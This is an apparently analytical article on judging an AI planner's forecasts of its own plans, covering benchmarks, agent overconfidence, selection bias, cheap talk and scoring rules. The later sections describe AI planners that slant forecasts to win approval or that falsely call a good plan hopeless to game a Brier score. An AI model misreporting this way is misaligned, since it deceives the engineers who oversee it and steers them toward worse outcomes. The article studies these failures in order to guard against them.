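Researchers have tested AI forecasting most thoroughly on elections, interest rates, wars and other public events. ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable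 from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above them on the market questions.

The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate, and the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. It also noted that the 95 percent confidence intervals overlapped substantially, which fits parity better than an AI lead. A test of equal accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is not evidence of a difference but does not prove that they are equally accurate.

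Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticized the comparison later that month. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objections are specific. The 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise theirs. Some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really data questions. The AI systems may also have been copying market prices, since forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

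The suspicion of copying has some support. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of 423,396 market forecasts, compared each of 527 entries with the market price that forecasters could see. Of these, 442 did worse than they would have by repeating the price, and none demonstrably did better after a correction for running 527 tests. Without that correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the price. But the superforecasters also saw prices, and at least one wrote that the market's figure was about right, so copying is not a reason to discount only the AI results.

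ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always saying 50 percent earns 50 points. Repeating the price would have earned 70.9. If 97 percent of past merges went well, an engineer can similarly check whether her planner's forecasts score better than saying 97 percent each time.

The scoring scale also changed. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported that superforecasters led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August their score had fallen to about 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus traced the fall to the scale's adjustment for the difficulty of the whole question pool. A planner's score can change for a similar reason when a team starts giving the planner harder work.

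Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids relying on an old human baseline by having professionals and AI bots answer the same questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had won by 17.7 points in the first quarter of 2025, 20.0 in the second and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four professionals still finished above every bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so the near-tie applies only to the best bots.

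Other contests have similar results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup that August. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. The best specialized systems now forecast public events about as well as leading human forecasters.

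That skill may not carry over to plans, because a plan forecast is conditional on someone carrying out the plan. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. The experts were working on a new test but had no results yet.

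Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what an action would cause. Suppose engineers approve merges only on quiet weekends. Those merges will usually go well, so a planner that learns from this record may predict success for a merge on the busiest shopping day of the year. The engineer wants to know what the merge would cause on that day, not how merges turn out when people choose good days for them. According to Alexander, the institute studies this difference in a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. A team with a copy of its database can similarly run two versions of a plan from the same starting point.

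### How well AI agents forecast their own work

Planners have done much worse when predicting whether their own work will succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. It used 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming problems that on average require changing 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and another copy of the same model then estimated the chance of success.

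The researchers asked for these estimates at three stages. Before the work began, the estimating copy could read the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw what the agent had done after 25, 50 and 75 percent of its steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished change, and in one variant the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving a number. It could not run tests at any stage, which made estimating harder than it needs to be in practice.

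| Model | Actual success | Predicted after seeing the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models' estimates of their success were far higher than their actual success rates. The estimates also barely distinguished working changes from broken ones. GPT's estimates had an AUROC of 0.58, meaning they ranked a working change above a broken one 58 percent of the time.

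Estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than those made after it, although they used less information. For example, one task required a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. The estimated chance of success was 45 percent beforehand, because the exact name of an internal setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. The estimating copy raised this to 82 percent after reading a plausible-looking change, but the change failed. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing a finished product shifts attention from how hard the task was to how reasonable the product looks. The pattern held for all three models, but with 100 tasks none of the individual differences was statistically significant.

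The agents' estimates of their chance of success fell as they worked. Claude's average dropped from 58 percent to 17 percent, below its real success rate. The fall was almost the same in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so an engineer could not have used it to decide which runs to stop. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the work progressed.

Asking the models to look for bugs improved calibration. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of failed changes given at least a 70 percent chance of success fell from 72 to 45 percent. In one case, the estimate for a one-line fix to a library catalog was 85 percent after an ordinary review. It fell to 25 percent after the bug search turned up a later function that would drop the new field anyway.

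For GPT, though, the request to look for bugs lowered estimates for good and bad work by about the same amount. Kaddour and colleagues achieved a lower ECE, 0.01, by fitting a correction formula to GPT's ordinary estimates. Such a formula makes the estimates accurate on average but doesn't change their order, so GPT was still as poor at telling good work from bad. For Gemini and Claude, the bug search lowered estimates more for work that failed, which suggests that they detected real problems, but these differences could have arisen by chance.

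*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) tested a more elaborate correction and also found that it improved calibration much more than the ability to tell successes from failures. The correction used 48 measurements of how certain a model had been about each word it produced during a task. On a very hard exam, ECE fell from 0.656 for the model's stated confidence to 0.031 for the corrected figure, while AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. A team with a few hundred scored forecasts can probably repair a planner's calibration, but the repair is unlikely to show which plans to reject.

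Kaddour and colleagues also found that agreement between models was poor evidence that a prediction was right. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same result on 87 percent of the tasks but were right on only 13 percent of those. After the bug search, they agreed on 44 percent of tasks and were right on 38 percent of those.

### Newer models and training for self-prediction

Results from late 2026 show smaller errors in some models. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks before taking any action. GLM-5.2, a leading model with publicly available weights, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. Two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. One of them estimated an 88 percent chance of success on a task it failed in all 32 attempts.

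On the easier set, GLM-5.2's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). It succeeded about 73 percent of the time, so forecasting 73 percent for every task would have been more accurate, with a score of 0.20 or better.

Some of the improvement may come from better work rather than better self-assessment. When Rodrigues and colleagues had four models design parts in a single attempt, the models' average stated confidence ranged only from 93 to 100 percent, while their success rates ranged from 36 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked well calibrated because it stated 95 percent confidence and succeeded 90 percent of the time, whereas DeepSeek V3.2 stated 99 percent and succeeded 36 percent of the time. A planner that always states 95 percent confidence will look well calibrated on easy work and overconfident on harder work.

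Requiring evidence helped more. In single attempts, 22 of 156 parts were "silent failures", meaning that the part looked valid and the agent declared it finished, but it broke at least one requirement. There were 5 silent failures when agents had to see measurements of the final part before declaring it finished, and 14 when they received the same kind of measurements but could declare success without checking their latest version. In plan approval, the engineer can likewise refuse to accept a forecast until the planner has rehearsed the current version of the plan on a copy of the database.

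Hathidara instead trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which worked through a simulated household, text-based games and a simulated shop. At every step, the model stated how confident it was that it would eventually succeed, and it was rewarded according to a Brier score. In tests on recorded runs, AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. When the model trained on its own live runs in the household, ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

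Part of the gain in the recorded runs came from the step number and the length of the model's output. A formula that used only these two did about as well as the trained model or better in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed the influence of both, AUROC was still between 0.63 and 0.81, so the model had learned something more. In the live runs, it mainly learned which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. An engineer could use such forecasts to decide which jobs need more care, but they would help her less in choosing between two plans for the same merge. The results come from a small model in simple settings, and larger models may learn differently.

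### Rejected plans leave no result

The engineer learns the results of the plans she approved, but not what the rejected ones would have done. Researchers who study bail call this the selective labels problem. A court can learn whether a defendant would come back for trial only if it releases that defendant.

The effect on a forecast's record can be severe. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 plans are harmful. The forecast flags 80 of the harmful plans and 45 of the harmless ones. The reviewer rejects all 125 flagged plans, plus 2 more harmful plans that she catches herself. That leaves 873 approved plans, 18 of them harmful.

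About 2 percent of approved plans are harmful, compared with 10 percent of all the plans the planner proposes. The forecast missed 20 of the 100 harmful plans, a miss rate of 20 percent, but it missed all 18 of the harmful plans that ran. A much better or much worse forecast would also show a miss rate of 100 percent among approved plans, because a plan that the forecast flags never runs. A team that scores only approved plans therefore cannot calculate the forecast's real miss rate, which it needs to decide whether to show the forecast to the reviewer.

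Without further evidence, the team can only say that the planner's rate of harmful plans is between 1.8 percent, if all 127 rejected plans were harmless, and 14.5 percent, if all were harmful.

The team can narrow this range by rehearsing rejected plans on a copy of the database and scoring the results, though a copy without live customers will miss some kinds of harm. Where the team can undo any damage, it can also carry out one in ten rejected plans, chosen at random, and count each result ten times. The choice has to be random because the estimate will be too low if the engineer picks the plans that look least alarming. For plans that could do permanent damage, the team has to rely on rehearsals and on experts who examine the plan without knowing the forecast.

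The company can also get evidence from differences between reviewers, as researchers have done with strict and lenient judges. Suppose it assigns plans to engineers at random, and one approves 95 percent while another approves 80 percent. The lenient engineer's record will include results for many plans of the sort the strict one rejects, but not for plans that both would reject.

### Rare harms need many cases

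A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If each plan has a chance *h* of doing harm, and plans are independent, the chance of no harm in *n* plans is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. For 300 plans and *h* = 1 percent, this is about 5 percent. So after 300 plans without harm, the team can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is about 1 percent or less. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three:

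*highest plausible rate after n plans without harm ≈ 3 / n*

To support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 plans with no failures. At 20 plans a week, that takes almost three years, and the company will probably have replaced the planner by then. A single failure raises the number of plans needed. To support a claimed rate of 1 percent, for example, the team needs about 475 plans if one has failed, instead of 300 if none have.

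The rule also assumes that the plans are separate tests and resemble future plans. If 300 plans all relied on the same nightly backup, and nobody needed to restore it, their success is almost no evidence that the backup works. A plan counts as harmless only after enough time has passed for harm to appear.

The Brier score is a poor guide to rare harms. If 1 plan in 1,000 is harmful, a planner that always states a zero risk gets a near-perfect score of 0.001 while missing every harmful plan. Stating a 1 percent risk as 0.1 percent worsens the expected score by only 0.00008. The logarithmic score, which Xu and colleagues also list, penalizes false certainty more heavily. A planner that gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if the event happens.

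A simpler check is to add up the stated risks. If the planner forecasts a 0.1 percent risk of harm for each of 1,000 approved plans, the expected number of harmful plans is one. If ten turn out to be harmful, the stated risks are almost certainly too low, whatever the Brier score. The team can also have the planner forecast more common events that often precede harm, such as a mismatch in record counts during a rehearsal. A few hundred plans may produce dozens of mismatches, enough to show whether the planner predicts them accurately.

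## Correcting for having picked the most promising plan

An engineer can use a log of scored forecasts to see how accurate a planner is over many plans, but the plan the engineer is shown is seldom typical. A planner that searches drafts several versions of the database merge, forecasts the result of each, and submits the one with the best forecast.

Suppose the planner drafts ten versions, each with a real 5 percent chance of losing records, and its forecasts are equally likely to fall anywhere from 1 to 9 percent. The lowest of the ten forecasts will average about 1.7 percent, so the engineer thinks she is approving a risk of about 1.7 percent when the real one is 5 percent. This happens even though the forecasts are right on average, because the planner picked the version whose risk it had underestimated most.

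### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. In their simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates of their value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect a disappointment of 0.85. When the true values differ, the highest estimate more often belongs to the best option, and the expected disappointment is smaller. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives it as 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and zero because of a mistake in a simulation.

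We can work out the size of the effect for any number of candidates. Suppose the plans' true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of *s*, and each forecast equals the plan's true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of *e*. The forecasts then have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *e*²). On average, the best forecast exceeds the mean forecast by *m* times this amount, where *m* is 0.85 for three candidates, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

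Part of the winner's lead is real and part is error. On average, the two contribute in proportion to their variances, so the real share is:

*w = s² / (s² + e²)*

The rest of the lead is the disappointment to expect:

*expected disappointment = (1 − w) × m × √(s² + e²)*

Suppose the planner forecasts how many hours of staff time each version of the merge would save per month, after subtracting the time needed to repair any damage. The average version saves 50 hours, and the true values and the forecast errors both have a standard deviation of 10. The forecasts then have a standard deviation of 14.1, and the highest of ten forecasts is 1.54 × 14.1, or 21.8 hours, above the average. Since *w* is one half, only 10.9 of those hours are real.

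| Candidates | Winner's forecast (hours) | Winner's expected true value (hours) | Expected disappointment (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 62.0 | 56.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 71.8 | 60.9 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 85.5 | 67.7 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 95.8 | 72.9 | 22.9 |

The planner is right to search, since a longer search finds better plans. The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the choice is sound and only the estimate of its value is too high. But approval depends on that estimate. If a merge has to save 65 hours a month to be worth the disruption, the engineer will approve one forecast to save 71.8, even though it has about a 72 percent chance of saving less than 65.

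The effect is large in some current AI systems. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test questions. In one experiment, the models started with instructions that already worked well and used 16 questions to choose among rewrites. Scores appeared to rise by 12.5 percentage points on one task and 14.1 on another. On 600 questions not used for the choice, scores fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second.

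### How an approval threshold selects for error

A planner that drafts only one plan can still produce forecasts that are too optimistic for the plans that go ahead. Suppose the engineer approves any merge with a forecast above zero hours saved. Hu and Tang work out a case of this kind, in which the proposed change is really harmful by an amount *e*, equal to the standard deviation of the forecast error. Over all such proposals, the errors average zero. But a proposal passes only if its error is greater than *e*, and among those that pass, the average error is:

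*e × φ(1) / (1 − Φ(1)) ≈ 1.53e*

Here φ(1) is the height of the standard normal curve at 1, and 1 − Φ(1) is the area under the curve to the right of 1, about 16 percent of the total. If *e* is 10 hours, a merge that actually loses the company 10 hours a month has a 16 percent chance of approval. If it is approved, its forecast saving averages 5.3 hours a month.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved that the same thing happens under almost any rule that gives plans with higher forecasts a better chance of approval. They also proved that a stricter threshold makes the forecasts of approved plans more optimistic. In the staff-hours example, if the planner submits one randomly chosen version and the threshold is 50 hours, approved merges save an average of 55.6 hours, which is 5.6 fewer than forecast. Raising the threshold to 65 increases the average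 saving to 61.1 hours and the average shortfall to 11.1. A team that raises its threshold after a run of disappointing merges should therefore expect the merges it approves to save more hours but fall further short of their forecasts.

Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated this effect by treating the estimated costs and benefits of 461 proposed Swedish road and rail projects as the true figures. They added random forecast errors and selected the 100 projects with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, costs and benefits each turned out about 15 percent worse than forecast. When it was 50 percent, they turned out about 30 percent worse. Studies of real transport projects have found average cost overruns of 0 to 50 percent, which some researchers had blamed on deliberate deception. Selection alone could explain overruns of that size,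 although it doesn't rule out deception. For the same reason, disappointing results from an AI's plans are weak evidence that the AI slants its forecasts.

### Shrinking the forecast towards the average

An engineer who knows how comparable plans have turned out can correct for selection by moving the forecast towards their average:

*corrected forecast = average of comparable plans + w × (forecast − average)*

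For the best of the ten merges, this gives 50 + 0.5 × 21.8, or 60.9 hours, which is below the 65 she requires. The formula does not include the number of candidates, but it still tends to subtract more after a longer search, because a longer search tends to produce a higher winning forecast and the formula takes more off a higher forecast.

She can estimate *w* from the log. If past plans with forecasts 10 hours above the average turned out 5 hours above it, *w* is about one half. Hu and Tang instead estimate it from the candidates' scores, by subtracting the variance that error alone would produce from the total variance. In the staff-hours example, the forecasts have a variance of 200 and errors account for 100 of it, so *w* is one half. In their test of this method with 16 questions, the winners' lead over the other candidates was overstated by 5.0 points on average before the correction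 and was within 0.6 points of the truth after it. The estimate of *w* from any single run was much less reliable.

When all the forecasts are equally noisy, shrinking them changes their values but not their order. When some are noisier than others, shrinking can change which plan looks best. Suppose the planner forecasts 72 hours for version A, with an error of 10, and 66 hours for version B, which it has rehearsed, with an error of 4. Shrinking lowers A to 61.0 and B to 63.8, so the engineer should prefer B.

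The correction doesn't remove errors that all the candidates share. If the planner wrongly assumes that an old reporting tool will work with the new table, all ten forecasts and their average may be 8 hours too high. Over 151 complete runs, Hu and Tang's correction removed most of the average overstatement but left errors of up to 8.5 points in some settings. The engineer should therefore shrink forecasts towards the average result of past plans rather than the planner's average forecast, which may contain the same mistake.

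How much the correction matters depends on the decision. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes how far the chosen option falls short of its estimate from *regret*, the loss from not having chosen the best option. In its simulations of experiments that compare two or more treatments, the uncorrected estimates were the best guide to which treatment to choose. They were also good estimates of the winner's value when the treatments differed greatly. When the treatments were similar, the least biased method was *cross-fitting*, which uses one part of the data to choose a winner and another to estimate its value. For example, with 20 rehearsals of each merge, the engineer could choose a version using ten and estimate its savings from the other ten. The estimate would be less precise because it would use only half the data.

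### When the forecaster has already made the correction

A good forecaster may not need this correction. If a planner has data on comparable merges, which save 50 hours on average, and accounts for how noisy its evidence is, it should shrink an estimate of 71.8 hours for one version toward that average and forecast 60.9. The engineer can then use the highest forecast without adjusting it. If she shrinks it again, she gets 55.4, which is too low.

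The statistician Philip Dawid wrote in 1994 that for a Bayesian "no further adjustment for selection is required" (quoted in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, 2020). A Bayesian forecaster starts with a *prior*, a belief about what such plans are usually worth, and updates it with all the available evidence. That evidence already determines which plan comes out on top, so knowing which one did adds no information.

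The argument depends on the prior. Senn (2008) accepted Dawid's logic but concluded that forecasters must choose their priors carefully. If the planner's prior puts the average saving from comparable merges at 60 hours instead of 50, it will forecast 65.9 hours for the winner, which is 5 hours too high and just enough to pass the threshold of 65. If its prior has the right average but twice the true spread, it will forecast 67.4 hours.

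The engineer can test whether the planner has already made the correction by checking its past submissions. If plans that were forecast to save about 70 hours saved about 70 on average, she should leave the forecasts alone. If they saved about 60, she should shrink the forecasts. She needs the record of plans that won a search, because a planner can be well calibrated over all its drafts and still be overconfident about the winners, for example if its drafts share errors.

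### Accurate models that promise gains that don't exist

Even a good record of submitted plans covers only the kinds of plans it contains. A search can find a plan unlike any of them, and it tends to select plans that the planner's model overrates.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a simple mathematical example of how wrong the forecast for the most promising plan can be, which we restate here in terms of servers. Suppose a server's output rises in proportion to its load, reaches 100 units at 99 percent load, and then collapses to zero at full load. A planner fits a straight line to a huge number of records taken at random loads. The line is within about 1.5 units of the true output at 99 percent of loads, but its highest forecast, 99.5 units, is for full load, where the server produces nothing.

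More data would produce the same line, and so would a second model of the same type trained on separate records. Shrinking the forecast barely helps either, because the forecasts have been so accurate that *w* is about 0.96, which lowers the forecast only from 99.5 to about 98.

Bastani and colleagues then tested a realistic problem, assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They simulated 33,000 past refugees and 43 locations, trained models to predict who would find a job where, and used the predictions to assign 1,000 new arrivals. They built the simulation so that no assignment could raise the overall employment rate. The models still predicted gains of around 60 percent, even though they passed the usual checks of accuracy, stability and calibration. Those checks measure average performance, but searching for the best assignment tends to select matches for which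 a model overestimates the chance of employment.

Retraining the models on resampled data did not reliably solve the problem. For one type of model, the false gains were as large as before. For another, they shrank but stayed large. For a third, they mostly disappeared, though not in other versions of the simulation. The practice being criticized is common. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions found in the journal *Management Science*, 53 used a predictive model to estimate the benefits of the decisions, and 35 used the same model that had chosen them.

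Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation does not show that real refugee matching fails. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, who include designers of the original matching method, checked the gains on real American data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026). They used actual employment results, rather than a model's predictions, for refugees whom the resettlement agency had happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them. They gave more weight to those whose placement had been less likely.

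On the original data, the model predicted that employment would rise by 13.2 percentage points, and the check gave a rise of 14.2. On newer data, the model predicted 8.4 points and the same check gave 4.3. Bansak and colleagues found no sign of the optimizer's curse across their methods, perhaps because their models already pull extreme predictions towards the average. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 14.2-point gain runs from slightly below zero to 28.8, so the real gain could be much smaller.

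We therefore can't tell from a model's accuracy on past cases whether the gains it forecasts are real. For the merge, we need to know whether the log contains plans like the proposed one. If all 300 past merges kept the old tables for a week, their results are little evidence about a version that saves time by deleting the tables immediately.

One remedy is to search for plans whose benefits a later test is likely to confirm. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) found that the plan most likely to pass such a test stays close to current practice and makes a small improvement. A planner that follows this approach gives up some possible gains for better evidence.

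### What to ask of a planner

The engineer should ask how many candidates the planner considered. The count should include abandoned drafts and plans she has already rejected, because submitting a new plan after each rejection is also a search. In the threshold example, a merge that costs 10 hours a month has a 16 percent chance of approval. A planner that submits ten different such merges, with independent errors, has an 82 percent chance of getting at least one approved.

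If she knew *w* and the average exactly, she could correct the winner's forecast without knowing how many candidates there were. In practice she has to estimate *w* and the average, and a mistake in *w* causes a larger error when there are more candidates. If she thinks *w* is 0.6 when it is 0.5, her corrected forecast will be about 2 hours too high for the best of ten candidates and almost 5 hours too high for the best of a thousand.

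She should also check how the runners-up scored. If the ten forecasts have a standard deviation of only 10 hours, and the forecast errors in the log have the same standard deviation, the candidates may not differ in value at all. The winner's forecast of about 65 hours then shrinks to 50, and she might as well choose the version that is easiest to undo. Ten scores give only a rough estimate of the spread, so she should compare them with scores from earlier searches.

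Finally, she should get a forecast for the chosen plan from a model that wasn't used in the search. If its errors are independent of the planner's and equally large, its forecast for the best of ten merges will average 60.9 hours. Selection alone would produce this drop of about 11 hours from the planner's figure.

Hu and Tang tested a similar check by scoring the first and final instructions on 64 new questions. This removed the average bias in the reported gains and cut their typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is still as large as a typical gain, so a check this small can expose a badly inflated forecast but cannot confirm a modest improvement.

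A separate model that learned from the same records may make the same mistakes, as the second straight line did. Rehearsing the chosen plan on a copy of the database is better because it provides new evidence. The engineer should also hide the second forecast from the planner until it has settled on a plan. If the planner can revise the merge until the second model approves, that model becomes part of the search, and its forecast will be too optimistic as well.

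## Forecasts slanted to win approval

Selection makes the winning plan's forecast too optimistic even when the planner reports its best estimate for every draft. A planner may also give a *slanted forecast*, which departs from its best estimate in a way that makes approval more likely.

Suppose the planner gives a merge a 98 percent chance of losing no records, when the evidence available to it supports only 85 percent. This could be an honest error, in which the planner overlooked a program that writes to the old tables and 98 percent is its best estimate. It could be learned optimism. Earlier training that rewarded answers people approved may have strengthened whatever made those answers reassuring, without the planner ever comparing an accurate number with one more likely to win approval. Or it could be deliberate misreporting, in which the planner has a lower estimate but states 98 percent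 because the lower one would lead to rejection.

An overly optimistic forecast could come from honest error, learned optimism or deliberate misreporting, and the number alone can't show which. An honest error should stay the same when nothing depends on the forecast. Learned optimism should grow as training on approval continues, so a developer can look for it by comparing versions of the model. Showing deliberate misreporting requires evidence that the planner had a less favorable estimate than the one it reported. For example, the log might show that a rehearsal lost 40 records and that the planner wrote code to recover them, then reported that the rehearsal had no problems. Even this is not conclusive, because an agent can lose track of earlier results during a long task.

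The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception without requiring intent. A signal is deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that differs from the sender's own, the receiver reasonably acts on that belief, and the action benefits the sender. An engineer who uses this definition doesn't have to prove a motive, but she still needs evidence of what the planner believed. If the planner is a language model, the only evidence may be the number it gives when someone asks in a different way.

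How to correct a slanted forecast depends on why it is slanted. More evidence can fix an honest error. If learned optimism adds a steady 13 points to the planner's forecasts, the engineer can subtract 13. This correction may fail if the planner misreports deliberately, because it can add more points once it learns that she subtracts them.

### How much a biased planner can tell the reviewer

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information an informed party passes on to a decision-maker when the two want somewhat different things. Economists call this setting *cheap talk* because messages are free to send and nobody can verify them.

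Suppose the engineer has to decide what share of a website's traffic to move to a new system. The planner knows the ideal share, *θ*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The engineer wants to move exactly *θ*, but the planner's training favors moving 0.1 more. Each loses the square of the gap between the share moved, *a*, and the share it prefers:

*engineer's loss = (a − θ)²*

*planner's loss = (a − θ − 0.1)²*

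If the engineer took reports at face value, the planner would report 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. If she subtracted 0.1, it would report 0.7. Exact reports therefore can't remain credible. Sobel and Crawford proved that the planner can credibly convey only which of several ranges *θ* lies in. At the boundary between two ranges, it must be indifferent between the two messages. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course on game theory, turns this condition into a rule for the present case, where *b* is the bias:

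*next boundary = 2 × this boundary − previous boundary + 4b*

With two ranges, the boundaries are 0, *x* and 1. The rule gives 1 = 2*x* + 0.4, so *x* is 0.3. The engineer chooses the midpoint of the reported range, moving 15 percent of the traffic when the message is "low" and 65 percent when it is "high". When *θ* is 0.3, the planner would like to move 40 percent, which is halfway between the two. Three ranges would require 1 = 3*x* + 1.2, which makes *x* negative. With a bias of 0.1, the planner can therefore convey only two distinct messages, however detailed its report looks.

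The same calculation allows seven messages when the bias is 0.01 and three when it is 0.05. At 0.25 or more, she learns nothing from the planner's report.

The engineer's expected loss is 0.031 with two messages, compared with 0.083 if she heard nothing. If she let the planner decide, it would move 0.1 too much and her loss would be at most 0.01. In this example, the bias hurts her more by limiting what she learns from the planner than it would by distorting the planner's own decision. But this holds only when the bias is small, and she may not know how large it is, so the result doesn't justify dropping the review.

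Yes-or-no approval can be worse. Wolitzky notes that no message is informative if the sender always wants approval. If calling a plan "safe" made approval more likely, the planner would call every plan safe.

Comparisons can still be informative. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and gains equally from selling either, so the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. Naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, an engineer may learn more by asking which of two merges is safer than by asking whether one is safe, provided the planner gains equally if either is approved.

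### How scoring can reward a false forecast

Instead of taking the AI's forecasts on trust, the team can score them against the results of approved plans. But scoring can give the AI a new reason to mislead the team.

Suppose a fault has damaged a table overnight and the engineer has time to try one repair before the shop opens. Plan A would succeed 60 percent of the time and plan B 5 percent. She will try the plan with the higher forecast, and the team will give the planner a Brier score only for its forecast on that plan.

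If the planner is honest, she tries A, and the planner's expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If the planner instead forecasts a 0 percent chance of success for A and 5 percent for B, she tries B, and the expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. The lie reduces the planner's penalty by 80 percent and the chance of a repair from 60 to 5 percent. Because she never tries A, nobody tests the false forecast for it. The planner will look perfectly calibrated in the log, since the plans with a 5 percent forecast succeed 5 percent of the time.

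The Brier score rewards honesty when the forecaster can't affect which event the team scores. An AI forecasting its own plans can affect this by influencing which plan the engineer approves, so it gains by steering the engineer towards plans with predictable results, including predictable failures. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an extreme case in *Decision Scoring Rules*. The best action could lead to any of several outcomes with equal probability, and another action always leads to the same bad outcome. An expert rewarded by the Brier score will always recommend the bad action.

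In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that the problem is not limited to the Brier score. Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that their result covers a single forecaster and a decision-maker who always takes the action that looks best. In that setting, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the decision-maker gets the action she would prefer if she knew the truth.

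Rewarding a second forecaster for improving on the first does not stop forecasts from being slanted. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only one third. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the forecast for wind hasn't changed. If the expert also falsely claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, and the expert earns a reward for correcting the solar forecast. A checking model that earns points for correcting the planner has the same incentive to misreport.

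A planner can learn this behavior without anything like a decision to deceive. Hudson points out that selection among models can produce it. If a team tries several planners, scores each one's forecasts for the plans the team ran, and keeps the planner with the best score, it is selecting for planners that steer the team towards predictable plans.

### Three repairs and what they cost

Researchers have proposed three main ways to reward honest forecasts. The table gives the planner's expected points in the repair example, counting a Brier penalty as negative points.

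| How the team scores the planner | Honest about both plans | Calls A hopeless |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for the plan tried | −0.24 | −0.0475 |
| Occasional random choice, with reweighting | −0.2875 | −0.6475 |
| A share in the result | 0.36 | 0.0025 |
| Competition with an honest rival | 0 | −0.36 |

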